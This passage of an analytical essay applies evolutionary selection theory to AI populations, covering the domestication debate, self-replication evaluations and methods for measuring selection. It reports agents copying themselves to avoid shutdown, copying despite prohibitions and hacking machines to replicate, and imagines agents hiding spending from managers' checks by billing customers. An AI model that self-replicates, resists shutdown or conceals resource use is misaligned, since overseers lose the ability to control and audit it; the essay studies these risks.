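Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think that AI development is getting close to this condition. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on major transitions in evolution. Their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, distinguishes breeder selection, which humans control, from ecosystem selection, in which the criteria for success arise from open competition and nobody sets them, as in Tierra.

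Boudry quotes several of Müller and colleagues' objections to the domestication argument, including that it assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which variants spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dogs also came from thousands of separate breeders. He adds that if many people select for different things, AI systems are less likely to converge on one selfish type.

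The Hugging Face family trees count against this last point, at least for the traits they cover. Developers made their decisions separately, yet licences and languages drifted in the same direction in one family after another. Some developers gave their models looser licences than the parent model's terms may have allowed. If a company's licence terms don't reliably carry over to models derived from its own, the good behaviour it trained in may not either. But behaviour may be harder to remove than a licence label, which takes seconds to change.

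A second objection is that selection happens at several stages. A company may select for docility, then a platform may select for engagement and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry grants this but calls it breeding by people with bad intentions, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. This disagreement is mostly about who deserves the blame. The selection term is the same whether we describe a platform as breeding engaging chatbots or the chatbots as exploiting the platform.

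Müller and colleagues also argue that farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect how easy an animal is to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans can control other species because their own cognitive ability is superior. On their argument, selecting for cognitive ability would also tend to make AI systems harder to control.

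Boudry condensed his case into a PNAS commentary, which Müller and colleagues answered on July 2, 2026, in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but he points out that it was true of nearly all domestication, including that of dogs, which people bred for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

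Ofria's experience with Avida suggests that this answer is too reassuring. He was a breeder in the full sense, but he judged programs by their behaviour in a test and ended up with programs that evaded it. He regained control only by measuring copying rates in the main population. A firm that tests its agents before release but never examines what they do afterwards would have no such check.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive systems gain leverage over people, which could help them acquire further abilities, including the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation. That would make ecosystem selection possible. Boudry answers that a language model only appears to deceive. A moth's genes spread if its misleading wing pattern works, but he thinks a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

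That seems right about any single copy of a model, but less so about successive versions of a model. The reward that OpenAI added in April 2025 came from users' reactions to ChatGPT, so an answer that pleased people by misleading them could shape the next version. El and Zou's training worked similarly. These feedback loops may be weak, and developers can reverse them, as OpenAI did, but they are the kind that Harris's result about deception depends on.

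Planning could speed up the transition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports Müller and colleagues' view that a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that provides them. Bacteria similarly pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, though without predicting anything. If a model did this, optimization would produce the variant that selection then spread.

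The disagreement about timing is harder to settle. Müller and colleagues asked in their original paper whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry considers this overblown, since the ancestors of the virus behind COVID-19 had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI systems have always been domesticated. According to the summary in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he thinks we are further from the danger than the three scientists suggest. The scientists respond that nobody should wait for certainty when human society could collapse. Boudry objects that caution can also kill people, as when countries avoided nuclear power and burned fossil fuels instead. This exchange is about policy and doesn't change what either side should expect to observe.

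In practice, both sides want to prevent AI systems from reproducing without supervision. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Such a rule requires a way of telling when breeding has turned into something else. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess five properties of a deployed system:

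- It can create new instances of itself without human help.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later instances.
- It has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, engagement or sales.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

The imagined firm's agents already have most of these properties. They differ from one another, copies keep the differences, managers choose among them, and they can rent machines. They lack only the first, because a manager makes every copy. For ordinary commercial agents, the main difference between the two scenarios will therefore be who or what decides to make a copy.

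### Predictions about acquisitive systems

Someone could check both positions against a firm's records. If domestication works as Boudry and Friederich describe, acquisition should follow the deployers' interests, which differ from one resource to another. Deployers usually pay for computing power, so they have a reason to retire systems that waste it, but many also profit from users' attention and so have a reason to keep systems that hold it. We should then expect systems to waste less computing power wherever someone checks the bills, and to compete more for attention.

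The most informative observation would be what happens when deployers' preferences change.

| View | While preferences stay the same | After deployers turn against acquisitive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication | Acquisition grows only where deployers benefit from it or fail to notice it, and lineages differ according to their deployers' tastes | It declines within a few rounds of copying |
| Breeder selection with limited evaluation | It grows along with capability, mostly in forms that tests and bills don't cover | Recorded acquisition falls, but unrecorded acquisition stays level or grows |
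| Ecosystem selection | It grows if it leads to more copies, whatever deployers want | It continues, and variants that evade the new restrictions become common |

The middle row describes how a firm could lose control of a trait while keeping full control of copying. At the end of the year in which managers copied heavy spenders, 700 of the firm's agents spent $50 a month and 300 spent $550. Suppose 30 of the heavy spenders charge the extra $500 to customers' accounts, so their bills also show $50. The managers then look at the bills for the first time, retire the 270 agents with $550 bills, and replace them with copies of the remaining agents. Every bill is now $50, so the managers conclude that they have solved the problem.

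The hidden spenders make up only 4 percent of the new fleet. But they close more jobs than the frugal agents, and managers still prefer agents that do. If each hidden spender leaves twice as many copies per round as a frugal agent, hidden spenders will make up 58 percent of the fleet after five more rounds. Average spending will then be about $339 a month, above the $200 that caused the alarm, while the bills still show $50.

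Planning could also make hidden spending grow. An agent that learned about the managers' new policy might move its own spending to customers' accounts the same day. An observer can distinguish planning from selection by looking at agents that were already running when the policy changed. If selection is responsible, each of them keeps charging the same accounts as before, and hidden spending grows only because the agents that hide their spending leave more copies. If the agents are planning, some that used to pay openly will start charging customers' accounts, even if the firm has stopped all copying.

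Restrictions could also backfire under ecosystem selection. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect controls to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that this would make feral AI systems very hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. One of his readers added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherit what breeders selected for. By analogy, escaped AI systems should at first be about as acquisitive as their domesticated ancestors and change only over later generations.

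The cases so far give some support to each side. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophancy update fits the domestication row, though flattery is easy to notice and users had complained loudly about it. Ofria's programs fit the second row, though they were far simpler than any language model. OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack is much better evidence of planning than of ecosystem selection, although another reader told Boudry that it had already erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI.

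In these cases, no one measured acquisitiveness before and after deployers changed what they rewarded. A large firm could do so by randomly choosing half of its teams and telling only those teams to copy the agents that close the most jobs per dollar. It would have to count the money that agents spend from every account, including customers' accounts. Domestication would have worked if total spending fell in these teams, but if only the teams' own bills fell, the managers would have bred agents that hide their costs.

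## Agents that can copy themselves or pay for their own computing

Managers make every copy of the imagined firm's agents. An agent that could start its own copies wouldn't need a manager, and one that could also pay for them wouldn't need the firm's budget. Several research groups have tested whether language-model agents can copy themselves, and a few hobbyists have tried to build agents that earn their keep. Reports on this work tend to run together four things:

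- Ability to copy: the agent can make a working copy of itself when someone tells it to.
- Tendency to copy: the agent makes copies when nobody has told it to.
- Inherited variation: copies differ from one another, and their own copies keep the differences.
- Unequal success: some variants leave more copies than others because of those differences.

Selection requires inherited variation and unequal success, which are Lewontin's conditions, and it requires that copying actually happens. The agents needn't copy themselves, since managers can do it for them. An agent that makes a million identical copies of itself has the ability to copy itself and perhaps the tendency, but selection can't act on the copies because they don't differ.

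Copying can also be a form of resource acquisition, because a copy that runs on a machine nobody assigned to the agent has gained computing power, whether or not the agent planned this.

### Evaluations of the ability to copy

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents running on two open models had copied themselves to a second machine. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They told each agent to replicate itself on another machine and gave it permission to use that machine, but didn't tell it how. A copy counted if it ran separately from the original and responded to a greeting.

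Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded in seven. Agents using more capable models generally did better. The researchers mainly chose models with publicly downloadable weights, because a copy of an agent that uses a company's model over the internet still depends on the company's servers.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested four capabilities separately: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, starting a copy on new computers and keeping it running there. The five frontier models tested completed many of the individual tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Because obtaining resources has its own score, an observer can see whether an agent that is good at copying itself is also good at obtaining resources.

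In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* reported a harder test, in which agents had to break into another computer before they could put a copy there. Agents running one Qwen model succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts, depending on the type of target. The success rate was 33 percent for both a smaller, newer Qwen model and GPT-5.4, and 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the best rate a year earlier was about 6 percent.

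Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the researchers said autonomous self-replication was "no longer hypothetical". But they had instructed the agents to copy themselves and had planted the weaknesses for the agents to find. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted by Futurism, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and doubted that an agent could move files as large as model weights around a monitored company network unnoticed.

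In the most recent of these tests, published on October 12, 2026, Anthropic examined whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete all of them in sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests with some security measures removed. In a separate experiment on a closed virtual network, one model spread another model to all eight available machines in four of five runs, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*.

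In a post, Anthropic predicts that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic's experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres, and none took place on the open internet.

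These results measure ability. In Palisade's test, the copy often ran on a different model from the agent that made it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have private weights, so these agents installed a Qwen model instead, along with the original's instructions and supporting software. Suppose an Opus agent with a success rate of 81 percent leaves successors on the smaller Qwen model, which succeeds 33 percent of the time. The lineage's success rate falls by 48 percentage points in one generation, and the Price equation would put the whole loss in the transmission term. From then on, each Qwen agent installs the same Qwen model, so the lineage has no differences in weights for selection to act on.

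Copies can also differ without passing the difference on. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, quotes a study of an AI worm whose copies repeatedly attacked difficult targets, each working out a new approach until one succeeded. This makes the worm harder to stop, but if the successful copy's own copies also start afresh, they inherit no advantage. Selection could favor the successful approach only if later copies inherited it, for example in their instructions or saved notes.

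### Copying without instructions

Pan and colleagues also report a case in which an agent copied itself although nobody had mentioned copying. The agent had to analyse a file about an upgrade while keeping the system and its ongoing processes running. The file warned that the old version would shut down permanently. The agent wrote that a shutdown would interrupt the ongoing processes, then took a new server and copied itself onto it.

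The agent seems to have used the server as a means to a goal, which is some evidence that optimization caused the acquisition. But the researchers had given it the goal of staying in operation, and they describe only one successful case. Repeating the trial with a file that says the old version will keep running would show whether the copying depended on the threat.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, measured the tendency more systematically. They put agents built on 21 models in charge of a simulated online service and told them to keep it responsive, without mentioning copies. An agent could add copies of itself to share the work. They ran ten trials per model and recorded how often the agent made more copies than the task needed.

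Agents running on Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 were equally able to add copies and did so in every trial, but only the Qwen agents made more than the task needed. They made too many in every trial, 66 copies in all, while the Claude agents made 20.

In a second task, an automated process kept removing copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. This time Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine of ten trials, and Qwen2.5-72B did so in none. A model's tendency to copy in one situation evidently does not reliably predict what it will do in another, so it is hard to treat that tendency as a fixed trait that lineages inherit.

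Zhang and colleagues also forbade some agents to use the cluster's resources. The o4-mini agents copied themselves in two of ten trials instead of nine. The number rose to three when the researchers added that failure would lead to shutdown. This difference of one trial is too small to support their conclusion that a threat to an agent's survival can override a prohibition. Their results also show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying but Claude Sonnet 4 still added copies in all ten trials, although they write that the Claude models obeyed the prohibition perfectly.

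Much of this copying looks like ordinary engineering. People often add instances to a busy service, and the test gave agents the tools to do so. Excess copies may come from carelessness rather than strategy. Qwen3-32B made too many in all ten trials when it answered directly and in eight when it reasoned first. We would expect the opposite if careful planning caused the excess, though again the difference is small. It would help to run a devaluation test, in which an experimenter tells agents in advance that extra copies no longer speed up the service, because every copy has to wait for the same database, and sees whether they still add copies.

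The table summarises what each test measured.

| Test | Task | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Copy yourself to another machine | 11 of 32 agents succeeded at least once | Ability |
| Palisade Research | Break into another machine and put a copy there | 6 to 81 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on model and target | Ability |
| Anthropic's network experiment | Spread another model across a closed network | Reached all eight machines in 4 of 5 runs | Ability |
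| Zhang and colleagues | Keep a service running, with no mention of copies | Over half of 21 models showed a marked tendency to copy too much | Tendency |

None of these tests followed several competing variants over generations, so none measured inherited variation or unequal success. In a smaller study relevant to inheritance, *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026), a chatbot persona directed its own transfer to other models, and the original had difficulty telling the result from itself.

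### Agents defined by a few text files

Model weights are difficult to copy because the files are large, but some agents have little that needs copying. OpenClaw is a free program for running agents that use a language model to do long jobs. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that text files in the agent's workspace determine its behaviour. One file, which the agent reads at the start of every session, describes its personality, values and communication style. As the agent works, it installs tools and writes down what it learns.

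*Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, March 2026) argues that such agents will probably spread before model weights do. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes. Even with a generous allowance for notes and history, they are about a millionth the size of a large model's weights. Everything else is public software or a language model that the agent uses over the internet. A copy therefore needs only the files, a place to run and a way to pay for the model.

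*Personality Self-Replicators* distinguishes two kinds of optimization in these agents. Individual agents try to reach goals and work around obstacles. If they also spread, selection acts on the population, because an agent can change its own files and pass the changes to its copies. Adding one sentence to a personality file creates a new variant. The essay predicts that agents will become both better at spreading and more inclined to do so, within the limits of the models they use.

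This would meet the requirement for inherited variation, but the files may determine less of an agent's behaviour than the essay assumes. One commenter pointed out that Claude has a fairly limited range of characters whatever its instructions. If the model's training determines how readily an agent acquires resources, lineages on the same model will hardly differ in this respect. Researchers could test this by swapping two agents' files, but not their models, and checking whether the acquisitive behaviour moves with the files.

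Agents could also redesign their successors. Another commenter expects many agents to consider what changes would help them operate better and deploy a copy with those changes. A third suggests that agents might merge with related agents or borrow parts of their files, so one successor could have several parents.

The dependence that keeps the files small also makes these agents easier to stop. Hosting companies can close their accounts, model providers can refuse to serve them and payment services can cut off their money. A commenter who ran an OpenClaw agent said it was passive and took no action without asking permission. Effective agents also needed expensive models. The essay's author replied to another reader that many evolving lineages go extinct, and put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20 percent.

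### Agents that must earn their running costs

Any agent that leaves its owner's control will eventually need money. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) describes Automaton, a project Sigil Wen released in early 2026. An Automaton agent has a cryptocurrency wallet, can rent computers and pay for its own language model, and can edit its own code. Its goal is to earn enough to cover its costs. According to Sigil's description of the project, an agent can also replicate, and it "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

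*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a preprint by researchers at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, describes the same cycle in general terms. An agent earns money online, pays its running costs, revises its strategy and uses the remaining money to launch new instances. An earlier essay, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, describes better tools and strategies accumulating as agents hand them down. In its imagined future, one agent has thousands of descendants within six months.

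Agents that can copy themselves or pay for their own computing would connect acquisition to copying more directly than any case so far. Hendrycks's argument about fitness depends on deployers adopting acquisitive systems more widely, and it is unclear how often they do. A self-funding agent needs only customers, and with more money it can pay for more successors. But how many it can pay for depends on what it has left after costs. An agent that earns $100 a month and spends $30 has the same $70 left as one that earns $75 and spends $5. Selection could therefore make agents frugal instead of acquisitive, much as competition in Tierra favoured programs that needed fewer cycles to make a copy. Selection would also work against agents that save everything and never launch a successor, however rich they became.

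The few accounts available suggest that agents have difficulty earning enough to cover their costs. The preprint's opening diagram shows an agent taking in $5 and paying out $0.75, but a blog in the voice of an AI agent describes a loss. In *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, samiopenlife reports that the agent cost about $30 a day, so its earnings would have covered less than two days. In a later post, *The paper got rejected. Here is what it cost*, samiopenlife acknowledges that someone else pays for the model.

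Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* claims more success, describing an agent that had run for more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, the hosting service connected with Automaton, and had paid for its own computing. Nobody appears to have verified this independently. Even if it is true, the payments don't show that the agent earned the money, since its owner could have funded its wallet.

No public dataset seems to track a population of self-funding agents and record what each one earned, which successors it paid for and how those successors differed from it. We therefore don't know whether selection has favoured acquisitive agents of this kind. It isn't even clear that any agent has paid for a successor entirely out of its own earnings.

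### Reading ledgers and family trees

If such records existed, total income alone would not show why it was rising. Suppose 100 self-funding agents each cost $30 a month to run, and launching a successor costs $35. In January, 80 of them earn $40 and the other 20 earn $100. Each of the 20 has $70 left and launches two successors like itself, while the others can't yet afford one. In February there are 140 agents, and average income has risen from $52 to about $66. The selection term accounts for all of this rise. If instead no agent launched a successor and every agent found work that paid about $14 more, the average would also reach $66, but the whole rise would be transmission.

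Money from owners can be mistaken for earnings. In another population, all 100 agents earn $40, but the owners of 20 enjoy their writing and add $60 a month to each of those agents' wallets. These 20 launch two successors each, which the owners also support. An observer who counts every payment into a wallet as income will find the same numbers as in the population where 20 agents earned $100, but leaving out the owners' payments will show that average earnings stayed at $40. This is still selection, but the owners are selecting for writing they enjoy, so it isn't evidence that earning money helps an agent spread.

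| Record | Selection for earning | Planning | Owners' subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of an agent that keeps running | Steady | Rise after the agent learns of an opportunity | Below its costs, with deposits covering the gap |
| Agents that leave most successors | Those with the most earned money left after costs | Those with work for a copy to do | Those whose owners deposit most |
| Family tree | A few lineages with shared inherited files become dominant | Unrelated lineages change at about the same time, or successors improve on their parents | Branches cluster by owner and end when deposits stop |
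| Average earnings after a freeze on copying | Stop rising | Can keep rising | Stay low |

Real records would be harder to interpret than these pure cases. If unrelated lineages all changed in the same week, a new language model might be responsible, so an observer would need to know which model each agent was using. An agent might also deliberately launch successors, spreading whatever traits it had.

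The number of successors an agent launches could also be misleading. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* expects agents to divide their money among many successors, because present agents easily lose control of their funds and a hundred copies are unlikely to lose everything in the same way. Suppose one well-funded successor has a 90 percent chance of becoming self-supporting, and each of a hundred poorly funded ones has a 3 percent chance. Dividing the money produces three self-supporting successors on average instead of 0.9. But about 97 of the hundred run only temporarily, on their parent's money, so an observer should count a successor only once it has covered its own costs for some fixed period.

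Payments between agents cause a similar problem. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents will get money from one another as well as from people. If an owner runs ten agents that buy services from each other, each agent's ledger will show sales even if no money has come in from outside. The observer would have to combine the accounts of all agents with the same owner and count only payments from outsiders.

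Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by creating a small population of agents in a closed market with artificial money. They could give randomly chosen agents an unexpected payment and see whether they leave more self-supporting successors, which would show whether money causes copying. They could also give half of the new agents their parents' files and the other half a standard set. If the successors of high earners earn more only when they inherit the files, earning ability passes down through those files. To test for planning, they could announce that the market will admit no more agents and that surplus money can buy nothing else, then check whether agents stop working once they have covered their costs.

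## Indicators that could be tracked in deployed AI populations

A closed market with artificial money would show how self-funding agents behave in a laboratory, but most agents in use work for firms or their customers. Those firms' invoices, deployment logs and version archives already contain much of the data an observer would need. The table lists six quantities that would help to separate selection from optimization. An agent's score is its acquisitiveness on test jobs, as in the earlier examples.

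| Indicator and quantity | Data, and who holds them | If selection is the cause | If optimization is the cause | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying rate by variant:** successors or new deployments per agent in a given period | Deployment logs (deployers); downloads and usage (model hubs, model providers) | Acquisitive variants leave more successors | No consistent difference between variants | One bulk order looks like many decisions |
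| **Resources per instance and per lineage:** computing power, money and access across all accounts | Invoices, payment and access records (deployers, cloud and payment companies) | A lineage's total grows because it has more instances | Each instance holds more | Spending charged to someone else's account |
| **Change within a lineage:** a version's score minus its parent's on the same test | Archived versions (developers) | Close to zero | Positive, and larger in versions that plan better | Retraining and new default settings also raise scores |
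| **Response to devaluation:** fall in acquisition when a resource becomes useless, minus the fall after unrelated news | Controlled tests (developers, outside auditors) | None until copying resumes | Large from the first decision | Agents recognise the test, or follow an inherited rule that resembles planning |
| **Same behaviour in unrelated lineages:** number of separate origins | Family trees and incident reports (hubs, developers, incident databases) | Few origins, then spread by descent | Many origins, once agents are capable enough | Lineages that share a model or training data aren't separate |
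| **Response to deployers' decisions:** change in acquisition after deployers alter what they copy | Dated policy changes and logs (deployers) | Running agents carry on, and the mix shifts over later rounds | Little change, unless running agents learn of the policy and adjust | Something else changed on the same day |

The firm has to report resources both per agent and per lineage. A lineage that spent $10,000 in January and $40,000 in June may have grown from 100 agents to 400, each spending $100, or it may still have 100 agents, each spending $400, up from $100.

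Devaluation tests are probably the most expensive of the six, because someone has to build a realistic task and stop copying and retraining during the test. A firm could save them for lineages in which spending per agent is rising, since planning may be causing the rise.

### Separating acquisitiveness from capability

If acquisitive agents leave more copies, managers may still be copying them for something else, such as better code. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, gave biologists a way to deal with this problem, which is to regress reproductive success on several traits at once. For two traits the equation is

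w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ε

Here w is an agent's copying rate divided by the fleet's average, z₁ is its acquisitiveness and z₂ is its capability, both measured in standard deviations. α is a constant and ε is whatever the traits don't explain. The selection gradient β₁ estimates how much w rises with one more standard deviation of acquisitiveness when capability stays the same.

Lande and Arnold tried the method on bugs found on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) reports that 39 of the 94 bugs were alive. The survivors' thoraxes were 0.06 standard deviations smaller than the average for all 94, so thorax size seemed to matter little. But among bugs that were alike in their other measurements, a large thorax greatly improved survival (gradient +0.58). Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have long wings (correlation 0.71), which were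 a serious disadvantage (gradient −0.74). The indirect effect through the wings was 0.71 × −0.74 = −0.53, which cancelled most of the benefit, and smaller effects through two other traits brought the total just below zero.

The same algebra works for agents. Let r be the correlation between acquisitiveness and capability, and let s₁ and s₂ be the total change that copying produces in each trait. If copies are faithful, s₁ is the selection term of the Price equation in standard deviations. Then

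β₁ = (s₁ − r × s₂) / (1 − r²)

and swapping s₁ and s₂ gives β₂. Suppose that in three firms r is 0.6 and copying raises average capability by 0.50.

| Total rise in acquisitiveness | Gradient for acquisitiveness | Gradient for capability | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Managers' choices favour both traits |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | Acquisitiveness spreads only because it accompanies capability |
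| 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.59 | Managers' choices penalise acquisitiveness, but it spreads anyway |

In the third firm, managers already avoid expensive agents when they can find equally capable cheap ones. The fleet still becomes more acquisitive, because most of its capable agents are also acquisitive. Someone who saw only the rising average would wrongly conclude that the managers prefer acquisitive agents.

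The full regression also includes squared traits and products of traits. A squared term could show that managers prefer moderate spenders to both extremes, and a product could show that spending helps an agent get copied only if the agent is capable.

Lande and Arnold measured selection within a single generation, by comparing live bugs with dead ones, and treated inheritance as a separate question. A firm that has just cut its fleet could likewise compare the agents it kept with those it retired, without a record of which agent was copied from which. To predict the next generation, it would also need to know how much of the difference copies inherit. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) gives the standard formula for one trait, in which the lasting change equals the selection differential (s in the equations above) times heritability. If the agents chosen for copying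 average 0.30 standard deviations above the population mean in acquisitiveness, but only half of the variation passes to the copies because each new team rewrites its agents' instructions, the mean rises by 0.15 standard deviations.

A poorly chosen capability measure can hide the effect the analyst is looking for. In the firm where managers copy whichever agents close the most jobs, extra machines help agents close jobs. If the analyst uses closed jobs to measure capability, the gradient for acquisitiveness will be close to zero, because managers treat two agents with the same number of closed jobs alike, whatever they spent. Yet the heavy spenders would lose their advantage if the machines were taken away. Svensson describes the same arrangement in animals, where body shape affects feeding rate and only feeding rate affects success directly. The analyst should therefore give every agent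 the same number of machines when testing capability.

Unmeasured factors are harder to deal with, as *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* warned biologists. Male widowbirds with long tails might win more mates because healthy males grow long tails and are also attractive for other reasons. Svensson recounts how Malte Andersson settled this by cutting and gluing tails, which showed that longer tails did increase mating success. For AI agents, a team's budget could confound the analysis as health does for widowbirds, since a rich team may let its agents spend more and also launch more of them. The analyst could add the budget to the regression, or copy Andersson by changing agents' spending limits at random.

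The biologist Alan Grafen also objected that such regressions detect selection in progress, when most biologists want to know why a trait exists. Svensson replies that many biologists, himself included, are more interested in selection in progress. Grafen's point matters for AI populations because once every agent in a fleet rents extra machines, no variation is left to analyse, and the regression can't show whether selection spread the habit. Firms would have to collect the data while their agents still differ.

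### A price cut as a natural experiment

A lineage's copying rate can change for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. Suppose that 20 percent of a fleet belongs to a lineage that scores 0.6 for resource acquisition and the other agents score 0.2, so the fleet's mean is 0.28. That lineage's provider then cuts its price, and deployers choose it more often until it makes up 35 percent of the fleet. The mean rises to 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.34, although no agent has changed.

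In a second fleet with the same starting mix, nobody changes the shares, but the score of every lineage rises by 0.06.

| | Price cut | Rise inside every lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the more acquisitive lineage | 20% → 35% | 20% throughout |
| Its score | 0.60 throughout | 0.60 → 0.66 |
| Score of the other agents | 0.20 throughout | 0.20 → 0.26 |
| Fleet's mean | 0.28 → 0.34 | 0.28 → 0.34 |
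| Selection term | 0.06 | 0 |
| Transmission term | 0 | 0.06 |
| If the shares return to 20% and 80% | Mean returns to 0.28 | Not applicable, since the shares never moved |

The cheaper lineage must produce about 2.15 times as many deployments per agent as the others for its share to grow this much. But deployers chose it for its low price, and its acquisitiveness came with it. This shows that copying can raise a fleet's acquisitiveness, but not that acquisitiveness itself gives agents an advantage.

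Planning is only one possible cause of the rise in the second fleet, so the next step would be to run a devaluation test on agents from several lineages.

A real price cut may also change how agents behave, because deployers who pay less for a model may give its agents larger budgets, and the agents may then rent more machines. If the cheaper lineage's score rose to 0.65 as its share grew, the mean would reach about 0.358, with 0.06 of the rise due to selection and 0.018 to transmission. Firms whose contracts fixed the old price would make a useful comparison group, since any change that also appeared in their fleets can't be due to the cut.

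The observer also has to decide whether to follow agents or models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of 30 prominent agent products let customers choose among models from different providers. Suppose customers respond to the price cut by switching 15 of 100 agents to the cheaper model and change nothing else about them. An observer who follows agents will see 15 of them jump from 0.2 to 0.6 and attribute the whole rise to transmission, while one who follows models will see one model gain users and call it selection. Both calculations are correct, but the second requires logs of which model each agent was using on each date.

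### Downloads and family trees on model hubs

For open models, downloads give a rough copying rate. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) released weekly Hugging Face download figures for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025.

Raw downloads are a poor measure of use because software fetches many models automatically. The program vLLM, for example, downloads a small model called OPT-125M in its routine tests, though few people use that model. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For many of their results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old. This age limit removes much of the automatic traffic, but it would also make a model that firms deployed for three years seem to fall out of use after one. That is a serious problem for a study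 of selection, because lasting a long time is one way for a variant to succeed.

Researchers also have to decide whether a model's copying rate includes downloads of its descendants. If people download a model 100 times and a compressed version of it 900 times, the original's copying rate is 100 without the compressed version's downloads and 1,000 with them. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid. For resource acquisition, including those downloads makes sense only if the compressed version behaves in the same way as the original, which would need testing.

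Records of descent are worse. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models efficiently, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026. Only 25.8 percent had information about the model's family. This information was missing for 54.3 percent of the most-downloaded fifth of models, and for more than 88 percent of the less popular models that make up most of the site. A family tree built from these records will therefore over-represent successful variants. Some of the existing information is also wrong, because users copy it from other repositories.

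Cleaning the data removes more links. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) kept only pairs in which both parent and child were identifiable entries, because some developers give a generic name or a folder on their own computer as the parent. When a developer had merged several models, it kept only the parent with the most downloads, so that merged models wouldn't appear more than once. This suits the paper's purpose, but in a Price equation it would give popular parents full credit for offspring they share with other models.

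Recorded creation dates can also be misleading. Laufer and colleagues note that Hugging Face began recording them on March 2, 2022 and gave that date to every older model, which creates a false burst of new models that day. They also found that the ten largest families grew along S-curves, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. A variant with a steady copying advantage gains share this way, but any popular product also follows this pattern as its market fills up.

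*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes filling in missing links by inferring which model descends from which. This could help with open models, whose weights anyone can examine, but it wouldn't reveal the descent of agents that share one model and differ only in their instructions.

### Usage shares measured in tokens

Downloads don't show how much people use a model. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, records usage. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used its records of over 100 trillion tokens to calculate weekly shares up to November 2025. Open models from Chinese developers rose from as little as 1.2 percent of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. If those models scored 0.1 higher or lower than the rest for acquisitiveness, a shift of that size would move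 the average score, weighted by tokens, by about 0.03 without any model changing.

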